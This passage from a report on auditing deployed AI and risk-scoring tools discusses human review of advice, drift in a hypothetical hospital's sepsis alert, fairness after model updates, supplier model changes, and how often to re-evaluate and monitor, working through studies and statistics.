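For 59 of the patients, academic doctors graded the plans from the records alone. They found that the advice cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The doctors who had met those patients put the reduction at under four points, which could be due to chance. The academics had more training and may have been right, particularly about patients with high blood pressure. But the advice may also have made the records more convincing without improving the care much. The advice prevented 30 malaria tests that would have come back negative, but it added 27 anaemia tests, of which only one was positive. An auditor who judges a protocol from records should also have someone examine a sample of the patients.

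### Mistakes that nobody can observe

Some decisions prevent anyone from learning whether they were right. A bank never finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it has complicated the study of risk scores in American courts.

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the person on a promise to return or to require cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a score based on age and criminal history, comes with a recommendation. If the judge requires cash, nobody learns what the person would have done without that condition. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) overcame this problem in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* by showing the judge the score in a randomly chosen half, approximately, of 1,891 cases in Dane County, Wisconsin.

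Randomisation makes the two groups alike, so the share of people who would have stayed out of trouble if released is the same in both. The judge either releases these people, which is correct, or requires cash from them unnecessarily. Correct releases appear in court records. If they are three percentage points more common in one group, unnecessary cash bail must be three points less common there, even though nobody can identify the individuals it affected.

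The judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases after seeing it, compared with 69.9% without seeing it, but the decisions were not detectably more accurate. No case was decided by the score alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how well it would have performed. They concluded that relying on the score alone would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge's decisions did. For violent crime, the judge was clearly better than the score as long as an unnecessary bail order was considered at least about a third as bad as a missed offender. These results come from interim data.

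*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse pattern in a newer trial of the same score, covering 9,855 cases in Utah. Judges there tended to be harsher than the recommendations. They released 18.3% of people without cash bail when they didn't see the score and 23.6% when they did. This increase doesn't show whether the decisions improved. Each jurisdiction uses its own rule to turn scores into recommendations, so an audit in Wisconsin would have been a poor guide to Utah. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026), a review of such tools, concludes that they have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

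### Is human review a safeguard?

An organisation might reply that none of this matters much, because a person makes the final decision and can reject bad advice. Two trials give that view some support. In the Wisconsin trial, the judge avoided unnecessary bail orders that the score would have produced. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) tested a chatbot that patients used before seeing a doctor. A classifier trained to distinguish the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other doctors did little better than chance, so the doctors were evidently not copying the chatbot's output wholesale. This result does not show whether they would have noticed a wrong assessment.

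The evidence from Kano is less encouraging. The model made about 3.8 recommendations per patient, and Abaluck and colleagues used another model to classify each one by whether it would bring the health worker's plan closer to the doctor's. Their averages imply that health workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would have brought their plans closer and 34% of those that would have moved them further away. If the doctor's plan is a fair standard, the health workers barely distinguished good advice from bad.

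In Nairobi, the main problem was that clinicians relied on the tool too little. A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of the advice to be safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed 20% of the advice, partly followed 57% and ignored 23%, and the panel considered 72% of those choices unjustified. In at least 439 alerts, then, a clinician had no good reason for not fully following good advice, even if the unjustified choices include every case of full compliance and every alert with worse advice. Both Nairobi studies used GPT-4o, and far stronger models now exist, but better advice would help only to the extent that clinicians act on it.

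Design can make review more effective. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 doctors worked on six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers planted errors in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light can only warn of mistakes that the other models don't share. Explanations are a less reliable remedy, as *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes, because they sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

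Human review probably works best when the reviewer knows something that the system doesn't and has time to use it. An auditor can count the errors that the reviewer corrects and the correct outputs that the reviewer spoils, and shouldn't give a protocol credit just for including a reviewer. Suppose a system gets 900 of 1,000 cases right. A reviewer who corrects 60 of the 100 errors but overturns 5% of the correct outputs spoils 45 cases, for a net gain of 15. If the reviewer overturns 10%, the review spoils 90 cases and the system would do better alone. This comparison assumes that the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. For sepsis they aren't, and a hospital might reasonably accept several needless calls to a doctor for each case that the system misses and a nurse catches.

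## Why an audit result goes out of date

The sepsis alert may pass its audit and the result may still be out of date two years later, even if nobody at the hospital has changed the model, the threshold or the instructions to nurses. The patients may have changed, or the way their data reach the model. The alert may have altered the outcomes that the hospital uses to judge it. If a supplier runs the model, the supplier may have changed it. Each cause needs a different remedy, so an auditor who finds that performance has fallen also has to find out why.

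### Different patients

Suppose the share of emergency patients with sepsis falls from 7% to 5%, while the distribution of the model's scores stays the same among patients with sepsis and among those without it. Sensitivity, specificity and the AUROC don't change, but the share of alerts that are correct falls from 38% to 30%. The predicted probabilities also become too high. The odds of sepsis have fallen from 0.075 to 0.053, which gives a calibration intercept of log(0.053 / 0.075), or about −0.36. The calibration slope stays at 1, so subtracting about 0.36 from the log-odds of every prediction would correct the probabilities.

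Patients can also become harder to classify. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the view of an expert group convened by the UK's medicines regulator, includes the example of the pause in cancer screening during the COVID-19 pandemic. When screening resumed, more patients had advanced cancers, and hospitals had to adjust the thresholds of models built on earlier cases.

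Rotalinti and colleagues classify drift by whether the inputs, the frequency of the outcome, or the relationship between inputs and outcome has changed. The classification does not identify the cause of the change. For example, if the average white-cell count in the sepsis data rises, the patients may be sicker or the laboratory may have bought a new machine.

### Different routines and late data

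Rotalinti and colleagues cite an evaluation of an AI breast-screening system in which a software update to the mammography equipment slightly altered the images. The AI model stayed the same, but the share of women recalled for more tests tripled.

Many such changes could affect the sepsis alert. The laboratory might start processing blood samples in batches, so that results arrive an hour later. Nurses might record temperatures every four hours instead of every two. The hospital might adopt a new definition of sepsis, which would change the answers the auditor checks the alert against.

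Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after launch. One, System B, was a sepsis alert. The study excluded any system whose developers had retrained it or changed its threshold, so the four models stayed fixed throughout. Each had met its acceptance criteria before launch. The table gives the results before launch, in the first six months and after that.

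| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Outcome delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration of hospital patients | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1 to 3 days |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3 to 14 days |
| C: diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2 to 8 weeks |
| D: risk of a bad outcome, from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7 to 30 days |

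Kopanitsa then looked for factors that changed with the calibration slope. In System A, the standardised coefficients were −0.42 for missing inputs, −0.35 for late data, −0.18 for changes in how common the outcome was and −0.05 for patient demographics, where 0 would mean no association. The order was the same for the sepsis alert. In both systems, the inputs that went missing more often were mainly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and unfinished staff notes. When Kopanitsa pooled the systems, leaving out one at a time, the data-supply indicators explained an extra 21% to 28% of the variation in slope, and the patient-mix indicators 5% to 7%.

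### Why calibration fell first

In System A's first six months, the AUROC hardly changed while the slope fell to 0.88. This is partly because the AUROC measures only ranking. But much of the pattern could also arise if the same damage affected both measures and the slope was more sensitive to it.

A stale blood result adds error to a score, and a fixed model makes no allowance for this. High predictions become too high and low ones too low. Suppose the scores, on the log-odds scale, follow bell curves of equal width for patients with and without the outcome. Let k be the share of the variance within each group that remains genuine after random error is added. A slope that started at 1 then falls to k, while the AUROC changes more gently:

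AUROC after = Φ(√k × Φ⁻¹(AUROC before))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Starting from 0.82 with k = 0.71, the formula gives 0.78, which is what Kopanitsa found in System A. It also comes within 0.01 of the later AUROCs of Systems B and C. For System D the formula gives 0.85, but the AUROC fell to 0.79, so random error of this kind can't fully explain the drop. Kopanitsa found that calibration in System D was most closely associated with changes in which inputs were available.

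Random error also pushes the average prediction up when the outcome is uncommon. For a patient whose true risk is 5%, an upward error of one unit of log-odds gives a prediction of 12.5% and a downward error of the same size gives 1.9%, for an average of about 7%. System A's calibration intercept fell from 0.02 to −0.36. If Kopanitsa measured it with the slope held at 1, −0.36 is the same value as in the example of the falling base rate. But the frequency of System A's outcome stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%, and a change within that range could explain a fall of only about 0.05.

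These calculations are consistent with worse data having damaged the models, but they don't prove it. Missing inputs and miscalibration both increased over time, and something else, such as a staff shortage, could have caused both. Demographic records may also miss a change in how ill patients are. Results from four systems in one organisation can show that an unchanged model may decline this much within two years, but not how often this happens. Kopanitsa did not measure whether patients were harmed.

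### When the alert changes its own results

A successful alert can also make a model look worse. Suppose the invented hospital's alert fires for 560 of 700 patients who would have developed sepsis, and early antibiotics prevent it in 100 of those 560. The records now show 600 patients with sepsis, of whom the alert caught 460. Sensitivity appears to have dropped from 80% to 77%, and the share of correct alerts from 38% to 31%, because the 100 prevented cases are not recorded as sepsis.

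The same effect lowers the calibration slope, because the patients with the highest scores get the most attention and then do better than predicted. Systems A and B prompted staff to act and lost more calibration than the other two systems, so some of their decline could reflect good care. Kopanitsa acknowledges this kind of feedback but did not model it.

Alerts can also bias the results in the opposite direction if they prompt the orders that the hospital counts as signs of sepsis, as may have happened in the test of Epic's version 2. Retraining on records with either bias could build it into the next model. Kopanitsa cites a 2026 report by Day and colleagues in which a clinical algorithm's success created an unforeseen problem for retraining it. The weeks without alerts in the planned pilot would help because they would show what happens to patients when alerts can't influence their care.

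Even undistorted outcomes arrive late. Outcome delay is the time between making a prediction and learning whether it was right. For the sepsis system it was 3 to 14 days, presumably because someone had to confirm the diagnosis. The invented hospital sees about 154 patients a day, so with a 14-day delay it sees about 2,150 more patients, 150 of them with sepsis, before it learns the first patient's outcome. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

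Missing and late inputs are visible as soon as the model runs, so Kopanitsa recommends using them as an early warning and confirming any problem later from outcomes. They can't reveal every fault, because a model can receive complete data on time and still fit the patients poorly.

### When the hospital updates the model

Updating a model to correct for drift can improve its average performance while making things worse for some patients. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) simulated an update using the records of 78,475 emergency visits. The original model predicted hospital admission from data such as age and vital signs. They compared retraining it on the same kinds of data with adding laboratory results, which only some patients had three hours after arrival.

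Adding laboratory results raised the AUROC from 0.767 to 0.802. A list of the 20% of patients at highest risk included 38.4% of all those admitted, compared with 35.9% after ordinary retraining. But among admitted patients who had no laboratory results yet, the list included 4.2% instead of 18.8%. In a second hospital's records, this share fell similarly, from 22.6% to 4.9%.

Most of the loss came from the model learning that untested patients are probably at lower risk. This is true on average, and the update improved the calibration of their probabilities. But these patients now had to compete for places on the list with tested patients whose scores had risen. A sepsis alert updated in this way could miss a new arrival who has not yet had blood taken.

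Siddappa and colleagues restored the catch rate among untested patients to 18.7% by giving them a separate threshold, and the list still caught 38.1% of all admitted patients. But with the separate threshold, the list caught 11.7% of untested Black patients at the first hospital, compared with 14.2% after ordinary retraining.

Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, studied repeated retraining of a model that predicted which weeks would bring repeated episodes of very high blood sugar. They used about 11,300 weekly records from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes. Up to 7% of predictions flipped between one version and the next. Unstable predictions affected 5.4% of participants from lower-income households and 3.6% of those from higher-income ones, a difference that would not show up in the overall AUROC.

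Retraining on all past data gave an average AUROC of 0.64 to 0.65, while retraining on the latest batch alone gave 0.60 or 0.61, about the same as never updating. Bilionis and colleagues write that the latest-batch method consistently widened the gaps between groups, but their averages are more mixed. Compared with retraining on all past data, the gap in the share of high-risk weeks detected was wider by age, family income and caregivers' education, but narrower by sex. These were simulations with fairly weak models, and nobody was treated based on the predictions. The results show how an update could do harm, but they don't support leaving a model alone indefinitely.

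A hospital might check an update by running the old and new models on the same patients and asking whether the gap between two groups has narrowed. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, explain why this can mislead. Suppose the old model detects 50% of cases in both groups, while the new one detects 50% in one group and 55% in the other. The true gap has grown from zero to five percentage points. With 500 cases in the smaller group and 2,000 in the larger, chance will make the old model's measured rates differ slightly. A gap counts as positive whichever group is ahead, so these differences don't cancel out, and the old model's measured gap averages two points. Chance hardly inflates the new model's gap, so the measured growth averages only about three points.

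Averaging ten such periods makes the estimate less variable but does not remove the inflation, which is worse when groups are small. With 35 sepsis patients in one group, 665 in the other and a sensitivity of 80% in both, the measured gap would average about 5.5 percentage points, even though the true gap is zero.

The method for calculating uncertainty also affects how often an audit reaches a definite conclusion and how often that conclusion is wrong. In one set of 2,000 simulated audits, Ceross and Zhu replaced one common type of interval with another of the same width. Correct conclusions rose from 78 to 376, but wrong ones rose from 3 to 43, and 13 of the 43 were findings that a gap had shrunk when it hadn't.

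A gap can also narrow because the better-served group starts to do worse. In an example with US census data, an update cut the average gap in false-positive rates between Black and white people by 0.7 points, but the rate for Black people rose by 0.6 points. When Ceross and Zhu weighted the same predictions to represent the population, the gap grew by 0.5 points. An audit of an update should therefore report each group's rates and identify the population those rates describe.

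### When the supplier changes the model

A hospital can schedule its own updates, but it may not know when a provider has updated a model that the provider serves. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two ways such a model can change. In version drift, the provider keeps the model but changes how it is delivered, for example through new safety filters, infrastructure or default settings. In product drift, the provider replaces or removes the model offered under a given name. If the sepsis alert used such a model to read doctors' notes, a new filter that blocked notes mentioning an overdose would be version drift, and sending the notes to a successor model would be product drift.

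Facchini tested how long an audit's results stay valid by repeating the audit. Language models read a pitch for a start-up and a short profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles differed only in the founder's university and name, which signalled gender and origin. The elite universities were Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua, and the comparison group was three lower-ranked universities in the same countries. Each run tested each of 216 profiles 25 times. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 model calls in total.

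By the second round, only one of the four original models was still available in its audited version. The table shows how much more money, on average, each model gave to founders from elite universities, counting a refusal as zero.

| Model in September 2025 | What happened to it | Elite gap in 2025 | Successor's gap in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Still available under the same name | €16,950 | €24,987 |
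| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google shut it down | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | The host withdrew it from the service that Facchini had used | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Mistral retired it | €24,084 | €19,691 |

GPT-4.1 received the same prompts a year later, and its elite gap fell to €12,966. In standard deviations of the amounts, the gap fell from 0.47 to 0.37, and an advantage for founders with French names over white Americans fell from 0.30 to zero. When Facchini repeated the run five weeks later, the elite gap was 0.38 and no effect had changed detectably, so ordinary variation between runs seems unlikely to explain the whole change.

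The statistical evidence is stronger for the overall pattern than for any one effect. A joint test of nine effects found a change (p = 0.005). But there were only 36 founder names, and when Facchini treated the name as the unit of analysis, no single change remained statistically significant after correction for the nine tests. The outputs also can't show whether OpenAI changed how it served the model or replaced it. In 2025 Facchini didn't record which model had answered, so the evidence that it was GPT-4.1 comes from the code that made the calls.

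The bias itself persisted. Founders from elite universities got more money in all 16 runs of the original pitch. When six models assessed six different pitches, the advantage held in 33 of the 36 combinations. Facchini attributes this to the models learning from similar records of past investment, in which an elite education paid off. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it. Facchini also doesn't argue that the preference is unfair, since an investor may learn something useful from a degree.

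The size of the gap between founders from elite universities and other founders depended on the model and the measure. Among funded founders, DeepSeek's successor gave those from elite universities €9,403 more than the others, down from €30,435. But the gap in the share of founders it funded grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reported an improvement. For Mistral, the gap fell slightly in euros but more than doubled in standard deviations, from 0.23 to 0.51, because the successor's amounts varied much less.

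Comparisons with successors also have limits. Only OpenAI's old and new models were tested on the same day, and the difference in their elite gaps was not significant after correction. The models in the other three pairs were tested a year apart. Facchini also developed the theory after seeing the data from the first two rounds, and repeated each 2026 run only once.

Facchini also examined the documents of five providers and one hosting company. The notice they said they would give before retiring a generally available model ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral both stated six months but gave three for the models in the study, although OpenAI's policy allows less for safety or compliance reasons. No contract guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same. If an organisation relies on an audit for a year, as New York City allows for hiring tools, the audited model could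 therefore be changed or retired before the year ends.

Recording the model's name with every answer, as the sepsis audit plan requires, would help with only some of these changes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 returned the same name in September and October 2026, yet its elite gap grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in those five weeks. Facchini can't say whether this was a lasting change or noise. A hospital could look for such shifts by keeping a fixed set of past cases and running them again at intervals after the audit. Running them several times at the audit itself would show how much the answers normally vary.

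## How often to re-evaluate

A hospital has three ways to decide when to re-evaluate its sepsis alert. It can fix dates in advance, such as every January. It can list re-evaluation triggers, which are events that require a new evaluation regardless of the date, such as a new version of the model. Or it can monitor the alert continuously and investigate whenever a measurement crosses a limit.

| Rule | What it is good for | What it misses |
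|---|---|---|
| Fixed dates | Slow changes that nobody recorded | A fault that begins soon after an evaluation, until the next date |
| Triggers | Known changes, such as a software update | Changes that nobody logged or announced |
| Continuous monitoring | Sudden changes in something the hospital measures | Anything it doesn't measure, and outcomes it doesn't know yet |

If a fault is equally likely to begin on any day, yearly audits leave it in place for six months on average, during which the invented hospital sees about 28,000 patients. Re-evaluating after each supplier update doesn't help when a model's answers change but its name stays the same, as Facchini observed. Monitoring missing inputs can give the early warning that Kopanitsa recommends, but it can't show whether nurses have forgotten how to screen patients unaided. The three rules miss different problems, so it makes sense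 to use them all.

### Working out the interval

*Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) treats the interval between evaluations as a trade-off. Frequent evaluations cost money, while rare ones leave people acting on an outdated estimate of how well the system works.

In their model, a system's reliability wanders at random. Let P₀ be the uncertainty just after an evaluation, measured as a variance, and let q be the variance that drift adds each week. After s weeks the uncertainty is P₀ + qs, so over an interval of h weeks it averages P₀ + qh/2. If k converts uncertainty into a weekly loss in money and each evaluation costs c, the average weekly cost is

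c/h + k(P₀ + qh/2)

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the last. If P₀ doesn't depend on h, the cost is lowest where c/h² = kq/2, which gives

h* = √(2c / (kq))

Suppose doctors re-read 240 patient records for each evaluation, at ten minutes per record and $100 an hour, for a total of $4,000. Suppose also that kq is $500 per week squared, so the weekly loss grows by $500 with each week since the last evaluation. The best interval is then √(8,000 / 500), or 4 weeks. With four times the drift, the best interval would be 2 weeks. The table shows the weekly costs at the original drift rate and omits kP₀, which is the same in every row.

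| Weeks between evaluations | Cost of evaluating | Loss from drift | Total per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4,000 | $250 | $4,250 |
| 2 | $2,000 | $500 | $2,500 |
| 4 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| 8 | $500 | $2,000 | $2,500 |
| 52 | $77 | $13,000 | $13,077 |

Halving or doubling the best interval raises the total by only 25%. Because of the square root, the total also rises by at most 25% if the hospital misjudges kq by up to a factor of four, so even a rough estimate is useful.

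The short formula holds when the random error in one evaluation is small compared with the drift between evaluations. Otherwise P₀ also grows with the interval, and the best interval is shorter than the formula gives. In the example, if an evaluation's sampling variance equalled four weeks of drift, the best interval would be about 3.4 weeks. The derivation also assumes that the loss grows with the square of the error, that staff can make repairs of any size, and that the system drifts steadily instead of jumping. Zhang and Esposito offer the result as a monitoring rule, not a full solution to a firm's problem.

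The formula also suggests different frequencies for different checks. At the same drift rate, the best interval for a full audit costing $100,000 would be 20 weeks. An automatic check for missing data costs almost nothing, so it can run continuously. If the cheaper checks lead staff to correct most of the drift, the full audit can wait longer, because its interval depends only on the drift those checks miss. If the remaining drift gave a kq of $74, the best interval for the $100,000 audit would be about a year.

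### How quickly one company's evidence aged

Zhang and Esposito estimated the drift rate of Zara, an AI agent that conducts live video job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. Between March and August 2026, reviewers watched 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches, roughly two weeks apart. They scored each interview on a checklist that included delays, interruptions and frozen video. Zhang and Esposito also had the firm's record of software changes.

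After adjustment for differences between reviewers, the agent's average score rose by 0.53 standard deviations. Interview-related support tickets fell by about 10% a month relative to other technical complaints, which is consistent with a real improvement. But much of the change in scores happened between the three recorded releases. The largest jump came in late May, seven weeks after the previous release, so re-evaluating only after releases would have missed it. Nothing in the change record explains the jump. The firm may have changed a setting without recording it, the supplier may have updated the model under the same name, or the mix of applicants may have shifted.

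Zhang and Esposito then calculated how long an evaluation stays useful if the firm releases nothing new. They took D, the largest change they had seen around a release, and asked when the uncertainty would grow to the same size:

s = (D² − P₀) / q

D was 0.20 standard deviations. Unexplained movement had a standard deviation of 0.086 per week, so q was about 0.0074. The forecasts imply a P₀ of about 0.003. This gives (0.20² − 0.003) / 0.0074, or about five weeks. After that, the firm could no longer tell whether a change as large as its biggest release had happened.

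The five-week estimate is very imprecise, since the 95% interval for the drift rate gives anything from 1 to 21 weeks. The index also moved in a few steps rather than continuously. When Zhang and Esposito set aside the late-May jump as well as the releases, the remaining scores were consistent with no drift. Five weeks is therefore a poor guide to other systems. The method is more useful, because an organisation with about a dozen comparable evaluations can use it to estimate its own drift rate. Zhang and Esposito did not calculate the best re-evaluation interval for micro1 because they lacked the costs that the formula requires.

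### Why raters must overlap

Reviewer A scored every batch, working alone until reviewer B joined in late May. On the same batches, B's scores averaged 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. In the batch of 10 August, B scored 43% of the interviews, which lowered the average by 0.43 × 0.79, or 0.34 standard deviations. The agent had improved by 0.48 standard deviations since early May, but the raw average had risen by only 0.13. Over the whole period the raw scores showed almost no trend, so a manager relying on them would have concluded that the agent was not improving.

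Zhang and Esposito could correct for this because both reviewers had scored interviews from the same batches. Both were scoring the same agent, so a consistent gap between their scores within batches came from the reviewers, provided that neither got harder interviews. A's scores also covered the whole period and showed the improvement without any correction. If B had replaced A, nobody could have told whether lower scores came from a stricter reviewer or a worse agent.

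A single correction for strictness would not have been enough, because B was far stricter than A about delays and slightly stricter about conversation structure, but flagged fewer critical failures.

The same problem can affect the doctors who decide which patients had sepsis. At least one doctor from the previous evaluation should take part in the next and read some of the same records as the new doctors. This overlap can't reveal a change in standards that all the doctors share, so it would also help to mix in some of last year's records without telling the doctors which ones they are. If a language model does any of the judging, Zhang and Esposito would treat each new version of it as a new rater.

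### Why evaluation needs repair

An evaluation has value only if someone can act on it. Zhang and Esposito prove that if repairs are impossible or fixed in advance, evaluating does not change the expected loss from failures, so the firm wastes the cost of the evaluation.

They give an example in which one of two parts is faulty, with equal probability. The fault causes a loss of 10, and each repair costs 1. If staff can repair only one part, they gain 4 on average by guessing and 9 if they know which part is faulty, so the evaluation is worth 5. If they can repair both parts, they gain 8 without knowing, so the evaluation is worth only 1. If they can repair neither, it is worth nothing.

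micro1 received findings every two weeks but changed the live agent only three times in five months. The adjusted rate of critical failures rose from 2.8% in late March to 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5% by August. The firm may have been slower to repair problems than to find them, although a preference for a few large releases would produce the same pattern.

A hospital usually can't repair a supplier's model, but it can change the threshold, retrain nurses or switch off the alert, all of which count as repairs. If its contract and staffing prevent all three, it should fix that before paying for more frequent evaluations.

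### Monitoring between evaluations

A control chart plots a measurement over time against limits that ordinary variation should rarely cross. The invented hospital sees about 75 patients with sepsis a week. If the alert fires for 80% of them on average (its sensitivity), the weekly figure has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 75), or 4.6 percentage points. Limits usually lie three standard deviations from the average, here at 66% and 94%. If sensitivity suddenly fell to 70%, a weekly figure would cross the lower limit after about four weeks on average. After a fall to 75%, it would take about six months, because the chart doesn't combine data from different weeks.

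A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, detects small declines sooner by adding them up. Each week the hospital takes the shortfall from 80%, subtracts an allowance of 2.3 points for ordinary variation, and adds the result to a running total that never goes below zero. The hospital investigates when the total passes 22 points. At a steady 75%, the total grows by 2.7 points a week and passes the limit in the ninth week. With these settings, each chart would falsely signal a decline about once a decade.

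Narrower limits make false alarms much more common. If a measurement crosses a limit by chance in one week out of 20, the probability of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. Limits of three standard deviations reduce it to about 13%, but with ten unrelated charts it is about 75%. Managers may start ignoring alarms if too many are false, as nurses can with the alert itself, so the hospital should choose in advance a few measurements that can raise an alarm.

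Repeatedly testing a growing set of data causes a similar problem. Ten evenly spaced tests at the usual 5% level have about a 19% chance of a false alarm. A sequential test avoids this by accounting for repeated checks from the start. Suppose the hospital wants to know whether an update has cut sensitivity from 80% to 70%. It starts with 1, multiplies by 0.70/0.80 for each sepsis patient the alert catches, and multiplies by 0.30/0.20 for each one it misses. If sensitivity is still 80%, the chance that the result ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the hospital checks. If sensitivity has fallen to 70%, the result reaches 20 after just over 100 sepsis patients on average, less than two weeks' worth.

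This test suits a question with a clear starting point, such as an update. A CUSUM is better for open-ended monitoring, because after a good year this test's result would be close to zero and a new fault could take a long time to show. All these calculations assume that patients are independent, but patients in the same week share a laboratory and a rota, so the hospital should check the limits against the alert's past variation.

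Outcomes may take two weeks to arrive. Meanwhile, the hospital can track missing inputs, the age of the data and the share of patients who set off the alert. That share should be about 15%, with weekly limits of about 12% and 18%. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) warns that the relation between such indirect measures and actual performance is highly unpredictable. For example, a flu season could raise the share without any fault in the model, while a fault that added as many false alerts as it removed true ones would leave the share unchanged.

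There is little evidence on which monitoring methods work best in practice. Andersen and colleagues found 39 publications that described ways to monitor clinical AI, but only nine reported clinical testing or use. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. The searches ended in November 2023, so newer work may have added evidence.

The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) describes an option that takes less work. Staff may not need to establish the right answer in every case to detect a change, as long as they use the same method each time. They can instead track how often the AI and the radiologist disagree. In the College's illustration, disagreement about collapsed lungs rises from 3% to 8% over two audit cycles, which prompts a review of the affected cases. With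 100 cases in each cycle, such a rise could easily be chance, but with 500 that would be very unlikely.

### Re-evaluation before launch

Test results can go out of date before the protocol reaches a patient. If a silent trial exposes a fault and the developers revise the alert, the earlier results apply to a version the hospital will never use.

Even a routine update can substantially change a tool's output. A draft of the College's guidance, *Practical guidance to Post-market surveillance of Artificial Intelligence tools*, describes an update to software that measures lung nodules on CT scans. An internal audit compared the old and new versions on the same scans. The two versions gave different nodule counts in 80% of cases, and in about 20% of patients the difference in size was large enough to alter follow-up. Results from the old version clearly did not apply to the new one, though the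 comparison doesn't show which version was right.

The hospital should rerun every test that a revision could affect. A new model requires rerunning all of them. A reworded alert screen can't change the model's sensitivity, but the nurses need to repeat their exercise. If the threshold changes, the hospital can recalculate sensitivity from stored scores, but the nurses need to repeat the exercise because they will face a different number of alerts.

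Reusing test cases makes a system look better than it is. Suppose the alert catches 240 of 300 test patients with sepsis. The developers study the 60 misses and adjust the alert until it catches 30 of them. Its score rises from 80% to 90%, but if the adjustments fit only those 30 records, it will still catch about 80% of new patients.

Choosing between versions can inflate the score even if nobody studies the misses. If ten versions all have a true sensitivity of 80% and make independent errors, the best of them will, by luck, score about 83.5% on average. Real revisions share many of their errors, so the effect would usually be smaller.

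Old cases are useful for checking that a repaired fault has not returned. The launch decision should rest on cases that the developers have never seen. The hypothetical hospital can collect 300 new sepsis cases in four weeks. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies promise not to view, keep or train on an auditor's test material without consent. It also suggests adding "canary" data, which is distinctive material that can later reveal whether a model has trained on the tests.

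### Published schedules

The *AI User Decision Framework* (2026), from the Council on Criminal Justice, a US think tank, has the most specific schedule. It calls for a full reassessment of "substantial-risk" systems every year, including any that influence arrest, bail or sentencing. Low-risk systems get a full reassessment before contract renewal. For systems already in use, it suggests asking whether the agency would approve them if they were proposed today.

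Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, lay out options from annual to continuous auditing. They judge that findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, partly because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Findings about logging and access controls stay current longer, and findings about who has decision-making authority stay current longest.

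| Source | Fixed dates | Triggers | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Yearly or half-yearly for slow-moving matters such as governance | Training runs, releases, incidents | Automated, for settings, model behaviour and patterns of use |
| Council on Criminal Justice | Yearly for substantial risk; before contract renewal for low risk | Major updates, new uses or populations, poor performance, concerns about rights, changes in law, better alternatives | Errors and results by demographic group; real-time analysis for substantial risk |
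| Royal College of Radiologists | Set locally, by clinical risk and workload | Changes to the AI, scanners or image software; more disagreement or lower sensitivity | Disagreement, share of scans flagged, turnaround time |

*Frontier AI Auditing* also proposes that findings expire automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. Each certificate would list the version, safety settings and form of deployment it covers, and the changes that require a new evaluation. The evaluation boundary for the sepsis alert already includes most of this information. The paper acknowledges that there is no consensus on how large a change to an AI system should trigger recertification, and it cautions auditors against overreacting to small changes.

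The radiologists' list includes equipment because a trigger limited to changes to the AI would be too narrow. In the breast-screening case described earlier, the AI flagged nearly half of all examinations after the mammography update. Staff corrected the problem by setting a new threshold for the updated equipment.

Triggers work only if the hospital is told about changes. The Council on Criminal Justice therefore wants contracts to require notice of every system change and a new validation after updates. Agencies could also refuse an update that alters the risk. However, an appendix to the framework has vendors carry out the triggered reassessments, so a vendor would judge its own update. This is odd because the framework elsewhere requires independent validation for substantial-risk systems.

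The yearly date seems to be an administrative convention, since the Council does not base it on a measured drift rate. A year is still a reasonable maximum interval between full audits if triggers and monitoring cover the months between. Where the law sets a shorter deadline, that deadline applies.

### When advice becomes the decision

A protocol can also change without any update if people start using the model's output differently. Suppose nurses at the invented hospital become so busy that they pass almost every alert to a doctor, dismissing only 5% instead of the 35% in the earlier example. Doctors would then receive about 1,416 calls per 10,000 patients instead of 969. The nurses' review would have almost disappeared, even though the written procedure still requires it and the model is the same.

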